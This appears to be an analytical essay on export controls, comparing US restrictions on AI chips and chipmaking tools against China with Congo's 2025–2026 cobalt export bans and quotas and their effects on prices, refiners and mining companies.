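Huawei designs China's leading AI processors, the Ascend series, and SMIC manufactures them. According to the Epoch AI article *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. Each 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 of an H100, so 910C sales alone came to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Epoch's median estimate of smuggled chips.

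Some of the silicon in Huawei's processors was made outside China. In 2024 TSMC discovered that silicon it had made for another customer had ended up in them, and it stopped supplying that customer. The Commerce Department then told foreign factories to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI processor unless they could show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

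Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. He was arguing for permission to sell there, and his figure cannot have included smuggled or rented chips. But Nvidia did lose legal sales, partly because China itself restricted the H20.

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much heat they could remove, and then estimated how much computing equipment the buildings could power. They conclude that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs were running there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest, had about 14 times as much capacity.

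Comparing the largest sites could exaggerate the gap if China spread its chips more widely. Production figures suggest that it doesn't. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Nvidia's B300 is roughly seven times as powerful as Huawei's new Ascend 950, so Nvidia produces some 25 times as much computing power. (The Ascend 950 scores only half an H100, less than the older 910C, which makes counts of Huawei's chips a poor guide to its progress.)

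Huawei trails Nvidia in large part because SMIC uses older lithography machines. SMIC cannot pack transistors as densely as TSMC, and Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese machines to replace ASML's best ones until after 2030. Huawei is compensating with larger chips, simpler number formats and systems that link 8,192 processors. It also plans to stack layers of circuits, but not in its Ascend chips before 2030, whereas Nvidia is due to start in 2028. Huawei is forecast to still be about four years behind in 2030.

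Chinese developers have also learned to train capable models with fewer chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about two months on 2,048 H800s, a small number for such a capable model. Allen points out that DeepSeek could not have admitted to using H100s without also admitting that it had broken American law, so its account of its hardware is not conclusive. Efficient methods are also harder to keep exclusive than a mine, because an American laboratory can read about them and use them on many more chips.

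Chinese models have stayed much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips. In the newsletter essay *AI*, Parekh (2026) puts the American lead in models at three to six months until recently and nine months in November 2026. He attributes the earlier, smaller gap to smuggled chips, rented chips and training on the output of American models. A four-year lead in chips and a 25-fold advantage in annual chip production have therefore given the United States a lead of only months in models.

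### Is a chip like an ore?

Metal keeps most of its usefulness in storage, as the American cobalt stockpile did for decades. Stockpiled chips also keep working, but they lose value relative to those of a rival that continues to buy better ones. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If a rival's purchases grew at that rate, a stock equal to 10 per cent of its annual purchases would equal 4 per cent after one year and 1.6 per cent after two. On Somala and Bye's figures, Nvidia's factories take less than a week to produce as much computing power as all of China's H20s have.

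However, steelmaking uses up chromium, while a chip works for years. A complete chromium embargo would eventually have stopped stainless steel production, but a complete chip embargo would leave China with the chips it already had and mainly stop it from adding more. It could not close a factory within weeks, as the magnet shortage did at Ford. A chip embargo is therefore a poor way to extract a quick concession, but a better way to slow a competitor over several years.

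Chips are also worth far more for their weight than most minerals. A server with eight AI chips weighs about 130 kilograms and costs roughly $250,000. Installed in such servers, the roughly 157,000 chips in Epoch's list of alleged diversions would have weighed about 2,600 tonnes and been worth more than $4.5 billion. The antimony oxides that reached American buyers through Thailand and Mexico weighed more but cost a small fraction as much. Smugglers can therefore earn much more per shipment from chips, and customs officers have fewer chances to find them.

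In principle, the small number of chip makers should make diversion easier to detect. Every Nvidia processor has a serial number, while copper or cobalt from different mines can be mixed in the same furnace, hiding its origin. Nvidia was able to list what it found at Megaspeed's sites, and some members of Congress want chips to report their location. But serial numbers help only if someone physically inspects the chips after the sale.

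Export controls on chipmaking machines are harder to evade than those on finished chips, partly because the machines depend more on the manufacturer's support. A company can run smuggled Nvidia processors without help from Nvidia's engineers if it can get the software. ASML's own staff have to install and maintain an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which weighs well over 100 tonnes, so no broker could pass one off as ordinary computer equipment. The controls on chipmaking machines are also the main reason Huawei cannot simply copy Nvidia.

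A refinery is difficult to build, but it uses decades-old chemistry and its product does not change. China needs to reproduce lithography, manufacturing, memory and software that are all still improving. Even if a producer 25-fold behind grew as fast as the leader, at 2.5 times a year, it would take about three and a half years to reach the leader's current level, and the leader would have grown further by then.

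### Camba's case for the chip controls

Camba compares how long each country's leverage would last if both used it fully. He finds the American position stronger on all five points of comparison.

| Point of comparison | China's rare earths | American chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | The shock is greatest at first, then high prices and public money bring new supply | China cannot learn from the newest chips and tools |
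| Replaceability | Many countries have ore, and Western firms know the refining methods | American and allied companies dominate chipmaking equipment |
| Precision | A ban also raises costs for China's own manufacturers | Performance limits single out particular chips |
| Feedback | Each use strengthens foreign support for new suppliers | Sales worldwide pay for better chips |
| Sustainability | Pollution, wages and clean-up costs reduce China's advantage | Large companies and investors can finance the next generation |

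His strongest argument is that rare earths are easier to replace than advanced chips. Western mines and refineries can solve most of the rare earth problem by producing the same metals, but by the time China makes a chip that matches today's H100, Nvidia will be selling better ones. Epoch's forecast that Huawei will remain four years behind until 2030 supports this.

His timeline supports his conclusion less than it seems to. He expects new refineries outside China to reduce its advantage if they reach their planned output by the early 2030s. Epoch expects China to have its own advanced lithography machines sometime after 2030. The United States and China could therefore both keep much of their leverage for the rest of the decade, which is as far ahead as most governments can plan.

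Camba's argument about precision is weaker. He cites a 40 per cent rise in Chinese prices for neodymium and praseodymium in August 2025 as evidence that restrictions hurt China's own factories. But gallium became cheaper inside China under the export controls, and Beijing has used licences to favour some foreign buyers over others. The American limits have been precise enough for Nvidia to design products just below them, which Camba counts as an advantage because it keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

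This is in tension with his argument about feedback, which is that China's purchases help fund the innovations that keep it dependent. A strict embargo would end those purchases, and a loose one would give China the chips. Beijing can also refuse to buy, as it did with the H20.

Camba also dismisses smuggling as too small to make up the shortfall, citing an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, or 6 to 10 per cent of China's AI computing capacity. Epoch's later estimate, which also covers 2025, is about a third of that capacity. Smuggling on that scale is significant, though the shortfall is still large.

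### A faster rival and an impatient seller

Critics argue that the controls have given Huawei customers with no better choice, which years of Chinese industrial policy had failed to do. Before 2022 a Chinese company that wanted to train a model would buy Nvidia chips. Now it has to consider weaker chips with worse software, and every company that uses one helps Huawei find and fix the faults. In a trade-site article, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, Hart (2026) says that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when licences exist, and that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia.

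The argument is right about demand. Magnet makers switched to substitutes after the 1978 cobalt shock and never gave them up, and Chinese developers who rewrite their software for Ascend chips may not return to Nvidia. The argument is less convincing about supply. Huawei's customers are willing to buy, but SMIC cannot make enough good chips for them, partly because of controls on chipmaking tools. China also had strong reasons to build its own chips before October 2022, because Washington had cut off ZTE and, in 2019, blacklisted Huawei.

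If the United States had restricted chips but kept selling the machines to make them, it would have given Huawei a protected market and the means to supply it. Since late 2025, American policy has been closer to restricting the machines while selling some chips. That approach takes customers away from Huawei and keeps its factories behind, but gives Chinese laboratories the computing power that Washington originally wanted to deny them.

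Sales pressure is the more immediate threat to the controls. Nvidia sold almost $18 billion of H20 chips in little more than a year, which gave it a strong reason to lobby for permission to continue. The 25 per cent fee gives the American government a reason to allow sales too, since $10 billion of H200 sales would bring it $2.5 billion. In the 1970s, American steelmakers also wanted to buy from a forbidden supplier, and Congress let them. Public scandal can create pressure for tighter controls. The remote-access rule came out in the same week as the statement on Megaspeed and a letter from 15 security and AI policy specialists asking the Justice Department to investigate what Nvidia knew about smuggling. A source told NBC that no existing national security investigation was targeting the company.

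The Washington think tank IFP estimated that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if there were no legal exports to China and no smuggling. If Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the United States would acquire less than four times as much. If every American chip company made equivalent sales, China could acquire slightly more than the United States. The two export scenarios assume aggressive sales, and Washington has not approved Blackwell sales to China. Approving them could still reduce the American lead more in one year than Epoch expects Huawei to reduce it by 2030.

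## Congo's cobalt export bans and quotas, 2025–2026

China and the United States have used export controls mainly against each other. The Democratic Republic of Congo, where the 1978 shock began, has restricted its cobalt exports since February 2025 to raise the price. It banned all exports for almost eight months, replaced the ban with strict quotas, and banned exports again on 30 November 2026. The second ban followed a sharp fall in prices, even though Congo had been exporting less than half as much cobalt as in 2024.

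### From glut to quotas

Congo mined about 220,000 tonnes of cobalt in 2024, more than twice as much as five years earlier, according to the column *Can the Congo tame the wild cobalt market?* S&P Global puts Congo's share of world supply that year at 73.6 per cent. That share alone adds about 5,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, twice the whole market's score in 2015.

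Despite this near monopoly, Congo was earning very little per pound of cobalt. Copper mines had produced far more cobalt than users needed, and early in 2025 the price fell below $10 a pound for the first time since 2015. The government takes a royalty on cobalt sales, so low prices reduce its income, as Benchmark's *What could the temporary DRC cobalt export ban mean for the market?* points out.

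On 22 February 2025 the state regulator, ARECOMS, suspended cobalt exports from both industrial and artisanal mines. The IEA's *Temporary suspension of cobalt export from the Democratic Republic of Congo* cites high stocks on the market as the reason. The regulator planned a four-month ban but extended it twice, until 15 October.

IEA's *DRC ARECOMS Decision No. 004/2025* sets out the quotas that followed. Companies could export 18,125 tonnes in the rest of 2025 and 96,600 tonnes in 2026, about half of what they exported in 2024. The mining companies shared 87,000 tonnes of the 2026 quota, mostly in proportion to their past exports. The regulator kept the other 9,600 tonnes as a "strategic quota" for projects it considered nationally important.

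Exports did not restart when the ban ended. Companies first had to pay a 10 per cent royalty in advance, have each lot sampled, weighed and sealed, and obtain a new certificate. No cobalt had been shipped by early December 2025, according to Mining Weekly's *Congo sets new export conditions to keep tight grip on cobalt* (2025). The regulator let companies carry their unused 2025 quotas into 2026 (*Congo gives cobalt miners until end-April to use 2025 export quotas*). But on 30 June it took back whatever quota remained unused from the first half of 2026 and added it to the strategic quota (SMM's *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas*, 2026).

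Congo exported 41,100 tonnes of cobalt in the first half of 2026, 59 per cent below the 2024 peak, according to *DRC Cobalt Exports Surge, Shifting Near-Term Bargaining Power to Buyers* (2026) by Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a Chinese price and research service. Mining companies' quotas for those six months were 43,500 tonnes, and the companies could also use most or all of the 18,125 tonnes carried over from 2025. They left roughly 20,000 tonnes unused, so paperwork as well as the quotas held back exports.

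The next table gives cobalt prices through these changes, in dollars per pound. Prices for hydroxide, the half-refined powder that Congo mainly exports, come from Argus' *DRC cobalt clampdown 'offers only temporary reprieve'* (2025), BNN Bloomberg's *Cobalt prices spike as Congo export halt rattles supply chain* (2025) and S&P Global. The metal prices for 2025 are from *Congo’s cobalt export shock spurs rally and doubts over supply*. Those for 2026 are general world prices from a Radio Okapi report in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026) and from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Мировые цены на кобальт упали на 24% в сентябре* (2026).

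| Date | Event | Hydroxide | Metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | First ban begins | 5.60–5.80 | just under 10 |
| March 2025 | First ban in force | 10.50 | – |
| June 2025 | Ban extended | 11.30 | – |
| September 2025 | Quotas announced | 14.60 | almost 20 |
| December 2025 | Exports still stalled | 24.80 | – |
| June 2026 | Unused quotas forfeited | – | 25.40 |
| September 2026 | Quotas in force | – | 19.20 |
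| November 2026 | Second ban announced | – | 15.20 |

### Why the price fell in 2026

One forecast in September 2025 was that the market would run out of cobalt before the middle of 2026 if Congo kept to its quotas. Congo exported even less than the quotas allowed, but the market did not run out, and the price fell by 40 per cent between June and November 2026.

The regulator blamed slower consumption, rising stocks and speculation. It seems to have been right about consumption. Phones and laptops mostly use batteries made with lithium cobalt oxide, and SMM's *Expectations vs Fundamentals* (2026) forecast a 22 per cent fall in production of this material in 2026. The Taiwanese financial news site cnyes reported that analysts described demand from consumer electronics as particularly weak. Makers of the nickel-cobalt-manganese materials used in many electric cars were cutting their production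 plans too.

Carmakers can also avoid cobalt by using lithium iron phosphate cells, which contain none and already power many electric cars, especially in China. Their use has held down cobalt demand for years. In 2025, Mining Focus Africa's *Congo's export ban not enough to clear the cobalt glut* already described weaker expectations for electric cars as part of Congo's problem. The shift is too gradual to explain why the price fell by a quarter in September 2026 alone, but it helps explain why buyers felt able to wait. High cobalt prices also give battery makers more reason to switch.

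Recycling was more important in 2026, though it was not among the regulator's reported reasons. SMM estimates that Chinese recyclers produced 2,000 to 2,500 tonnes of cobalt in June 2025 and 4,000 to 4,500 tonnes in June 2026. Their share of China's cobalt raw material rose from about 13 per cent in early 2025 to 34 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, partly because less was arriving from Congo. The extra 2,000 tonnes a month equals roughly a quarter of the exports that the quotas removed. American scrap dealers also recycled more cobalt after 1978, but they had far less old cobalt to work with.

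Indonesia, the second-largest producer, recovers cobalt from nickel ore, and its government has no plans to limit output. S&P Global expects Congo's share of world supply to fall by 22 percentage points by 2035, partly because of Indonesian growth. There is less evidence that Indonesian cobalt caused the fall in 2026. Indonesia's expansion may also be slower than buyers hope. Its plants need sulphuric acid, and a sulphur shortage was threatening the country's nickel plans in November, according to a headline in The Northern Miner.

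The regulator's claim about stocks is true, but it reflects badly on its policy, because Chinese companies used up some of their stocks in the first half of the year while unsold cobalt piled up in Congo. The Chinese company CMOC mined almost 100,000 tonnes in Congo in the first nine months of 2026 and sold fewer than 13,000, according to *Congo's cobalt restrictions drive up Glencore's copper costs* (Peyper, 2026). The difference, about 87,000 tonnes, is as much as all the mining companies together were allowed to export in a year. Traders had warned Argus in February 2025 that a ban would only move the surplus back to Congo.

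The forfeiture rule's 30 June deadline led exporters to almost double their hydroxide shipments that month. Cargo takes two to three months to reach China via Durban, South Africa, so SMM expected most of the June shipments to arrive in August and September. World prices fell by 24 per cent in September. The Russian report attributes this to weak Chinese demand, but a large delivery to already well-supplied buyers must have added to the fall.

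The price formula gives a rough idea of how quickly the market adapted. Congo's exports in the first nine months of 2026 were 58 per cent below the same months of 2024, which removed about 42 per cent of the world's mined supply. The metal price in June was about 2.5 times its level before the first ban, which implies an elasticity of 0.6. By November the multiple was only 1.5, so Congo was gaining much less from the same cut in exports, and the implied elasticity had risen to 1.3. These elasticities combine the responses of users, recyclers and owners of stocks with the fall in demand, so they overstate how much users alone had adapted.

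### Congolese ore, Chinese refineries

When Congo nationalised its mines at the end of 1966, it needed Belgians to run them and sell the metal. Today foreign companies again own most of the large mines, but many of the owners are Chinese. CMOC controls Tenke Fungurume and Kisanfu, which produced 40.6 per cent of Congo's cobalt in 2024, or about 30 per cent of the world's. Zijin Mining and the Sicomines venture are also Chinese. CMOC, Eurasian Resources Group and Switzerland-based Glencore hold the three largest export quotas.

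Artisanal miners' share of world cobalt supply fell from 11 per cent in 2022 to 1 per cent in 2024, according to CRU's *Cobalt curbs beyond the DRC's export ban extension*. They dug less as the price dropped.

Very little of the hydroxide is refined into finished metal or battery chemicals in Congo. Chinese refiners do most of that work. Export records for early 2026 list China as the destination for 59 per cent of shipments by weight and "China/Hong Kong" for another 6 per cent. South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia account for 31 per cent, but much of that cobalt is only in transit to a port. Glencore's largest Congolese operation sold 19,800 tonnes of hydroxide to its parent company and registered China as the destination for just 34 tonnes of it, while Tenke Fungurume registered China as the destination for all of its shipments.

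Congo has a strong hold on cobalt mining, as China does on refining. Congo can halt exports and leave Chinese refineries short of material within a few months. But it has few other places to sell cobalt hydroxide, so it cannot easily punish Chinese refiners while supplying someone else. China can withhold rare earth magnets from some buyers while supplying others, because Chinese factories carry out every stage of production.

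### Who pays for the restrictions

CMOC has the most cobalt to sell and called for an end to the first ban. Its shares fell by as much as 7.2 per cent in Shanghai when Congo announced the quotas. It has still kept mining at full speed, because its mines produce cobalt along with copper and the quotas limit only exports. At November's prices, its unsold cobalt from 2026 would be worth more than $2 billion, although it could not sell that much without driving the price down.

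Glencore had enough cobalt in storage to fill its export quotas, so it gave priority to copper and cut its cobalt production by 52 per cent, to 13,700 tonnes in nine months. In 1978, by contrast, Gécamines mined the ore richest in cobalt first.

Glencore counts cobalt revenue as a reduction in the cost of its copper. In December 2026 it raised its estimate of that cost for the year to $2.44 a pound, from $2.25 in August. Peyper's headline attributes the increase to Congo's restrictions, but Glencore blamed lower cobalt sales for only half of it. The other half came from non-cash accounting adjustments. The restrictions therefore added about 4 per cent to the August forecast, which gives the company little reason to leave Congo.

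Chinese refiners without their own mines did badly while cobalt hydroxide, their raw material, was scarce. On 9 December 2025 it cost $24.80 a pound, more than the $24.23 S&P Global's analysts forecast for finished metal in Europe in the next quarter. By June 2026 some refiners were losing nearly 100,000 yuan on each tonne of refined cobalt, or about a fifth of the production cost, and others had cut or stopped production. Shipments that arrived later that summer gave refiners more bargaining power.

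Congo's treasury gained at first. Congo exported 61,441 tonnes of cobalt in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026). At that volume, cobalt hydroxide had to sell for about 2.4 times its old price to bring in the same revenue, or $13.50 a pound based on the price just before the first ban. It sold for far more than that in December 2025, but by late November 2026 the price had fallen by almost half from its April peak, to little more than twice the old price. Congo was then earning roughly what it had earned before the restrictions, and it had also lost nearly all its cobalt revenue during the 2025 ban. The regulator therefore had good reason to think the quotas were no longer working.

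The losses are also uneven within Congo. CRU expected Lualaba and Haut-Katanga, provinces that rely heavily on mining, to press for an end to the first ban. Limiting mine production would address the surplus more directly than limiting exports, but it would also cut copper output, and the government taxes both metals.

### Price, processing or diplomacy?

Congo's second stated aim is to refine more cobalt at home. The Kinshasa newspaper La Prospérité (in allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa*, 2026) presents the November ban chiefly as a way to force companies to process cobalt locally, but the regulator's announcement, as Radio Okapi reported it, is about prices and surplus supply. A refinery takes years to build and needs reliable electricity, which Congo often lacks, so a ban due for review in four months gives companies little reason to invest in one.

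The quota rules work against independent refiners. A company that runs a refinery but has not mined in the past five years gets no share of the ordinary quota, and one that processes other companies' ore can lose its share. Such a refiner would depend on the strategic quota, which the regulator allocates at its discretion. In June 2026 the regulator added the unused export rights to that quota and promised to use them partly for local processing. Price is the main aim for now, and local processing is a longer-term hope.

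Congo has shown little sign of using the bans to change another government's policy. Both applied to every destination, and the regulator has tied their end to stocks, demand and the price. By the definitions used for the earlier cases, Congo is withholding cobalt for money, as Zaire and Zambia did when they set a joint price in 1984. Congo's market share is now so large that it doesn't need a partner who might undercut it.

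Congo has used access to its minerals in diplomacy. On 4 December 2025 it signed a partnership with Washington, which was also trying to broker peace between Congo and Rwanda. The agreement gives American investors the first opportunity to bid for certain mineral projects, according to ABC News' *World's biggest producer Congo suspends export of cobalt critical for batteries* (2026). Mapenziyake (2026), in *RDC : nouvelle suspension des exportations de cobalt*, mentions American interest in the mines of the company Chemaf and American support for the railway to Lobito in Angola, which war had closed in 1975.

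American buyers do not seem to have received any exemption in return for the partnership. Congo had already replaced the first ban with quotas when it signed, and the second ban, almost a year later, made no exception for the United States. The United States imported 695 tonnes of cobalt metal and chemicals in November 2025, 37 per cent less than in October (USGS, *Cobalt in November 2025*, 2026), though a single month is weak evidence. That year the Pentagon was also trying to buy up to 7,500 tonnes for its stockpile, so the higher price hurt the US government directly.

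S&P Global said in January 2026 that the peace deal might divert some Congolese cobalt away from China. The strategic quota would be the obvious way to do this, because the regulator could give it to a refinery that supplied American customers without publishing a rule that favoured them.

### How much cobalt is in an AI chip?

Some chip factories use cobalt films a few nanometres thick to line or cap the copper wires inside processors. Ten such films, each 5 nanometres thick and covering a whole 30-centimetre wafer, would contain about 31 milligrams of cobalt. A wafer holds roughly 60 of the largest processors, so each would contain about half a milligram. If each of the 6 million AI chips that Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 used two pieces of silicon like this, together they would contain about 6 kilograms of cobalt.

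This is an upper-end illustration, and it leaves out the metal the factory would waste. Even if the factory used a hundred times as much cobalt as ended up on the chips, the total would be well under a tonne. Congo could not slow the production of AI processors by withholding cobalt, because a chipmaker could outbid every other user for the little it needs.

Batteries are the largest use of cobalt, and jet engines still need it. A data centre may have some in its backup batteries, but its owner can choose lead-acid or lithium iron phosphate batteries instead. The companies most exposed to a long ban are those that make phones, laptops, cobalt-based car batteries and jet engines. Engine makers found cobalt hard to replace after 1978.

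### The second ban

The regulator decided on the new suspension on 9 November 2026 and announced it on the 23rd. Companies had until the 29th to ship their cobalt, and the ban then applied even to cargoes that already had permission to leave. The regulator will review the suspension after four months, but exports will resume only if it makes a new decision. It also plans to change how it allocates quotas.

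The Northern Miner's *Cobalt price jumps 33% ahead of Congo export ban* (2026), citing BMO Capital Markets, reports that the price rose 33 per cent in the week of the announcement. If it started from the $33,500 a tonne that Radio Okapi reported, it reached about $44,500, still a fifth below its June level. The ban could not yet have left any refinery short of cobalt, because shipments that left Congo before the deadline would keep reaching China into early 2027. Buyers were reacting to expectations, as they had in 2013, when prices rose 30 per cent before a Congolese ban on exporting cobalt concentrate. Congo then exempted several large producers from that ban.

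At the 2026 quota rate, four months without exports would keep about 32,000 tonnes off the market. CMOC alone has added more than twice that to its unsold stock this year, and buyers know it will want to sell. Industry participants told S&P Global in November that the ban could support prices for a while, but that only deeper production cuts and stronger demand would remove the surplus. Glencore's plans for 2027 assume that some form of quota will return in the second quarter, which its chief financial officer, Steve Kalmin, called "highly uncertain".
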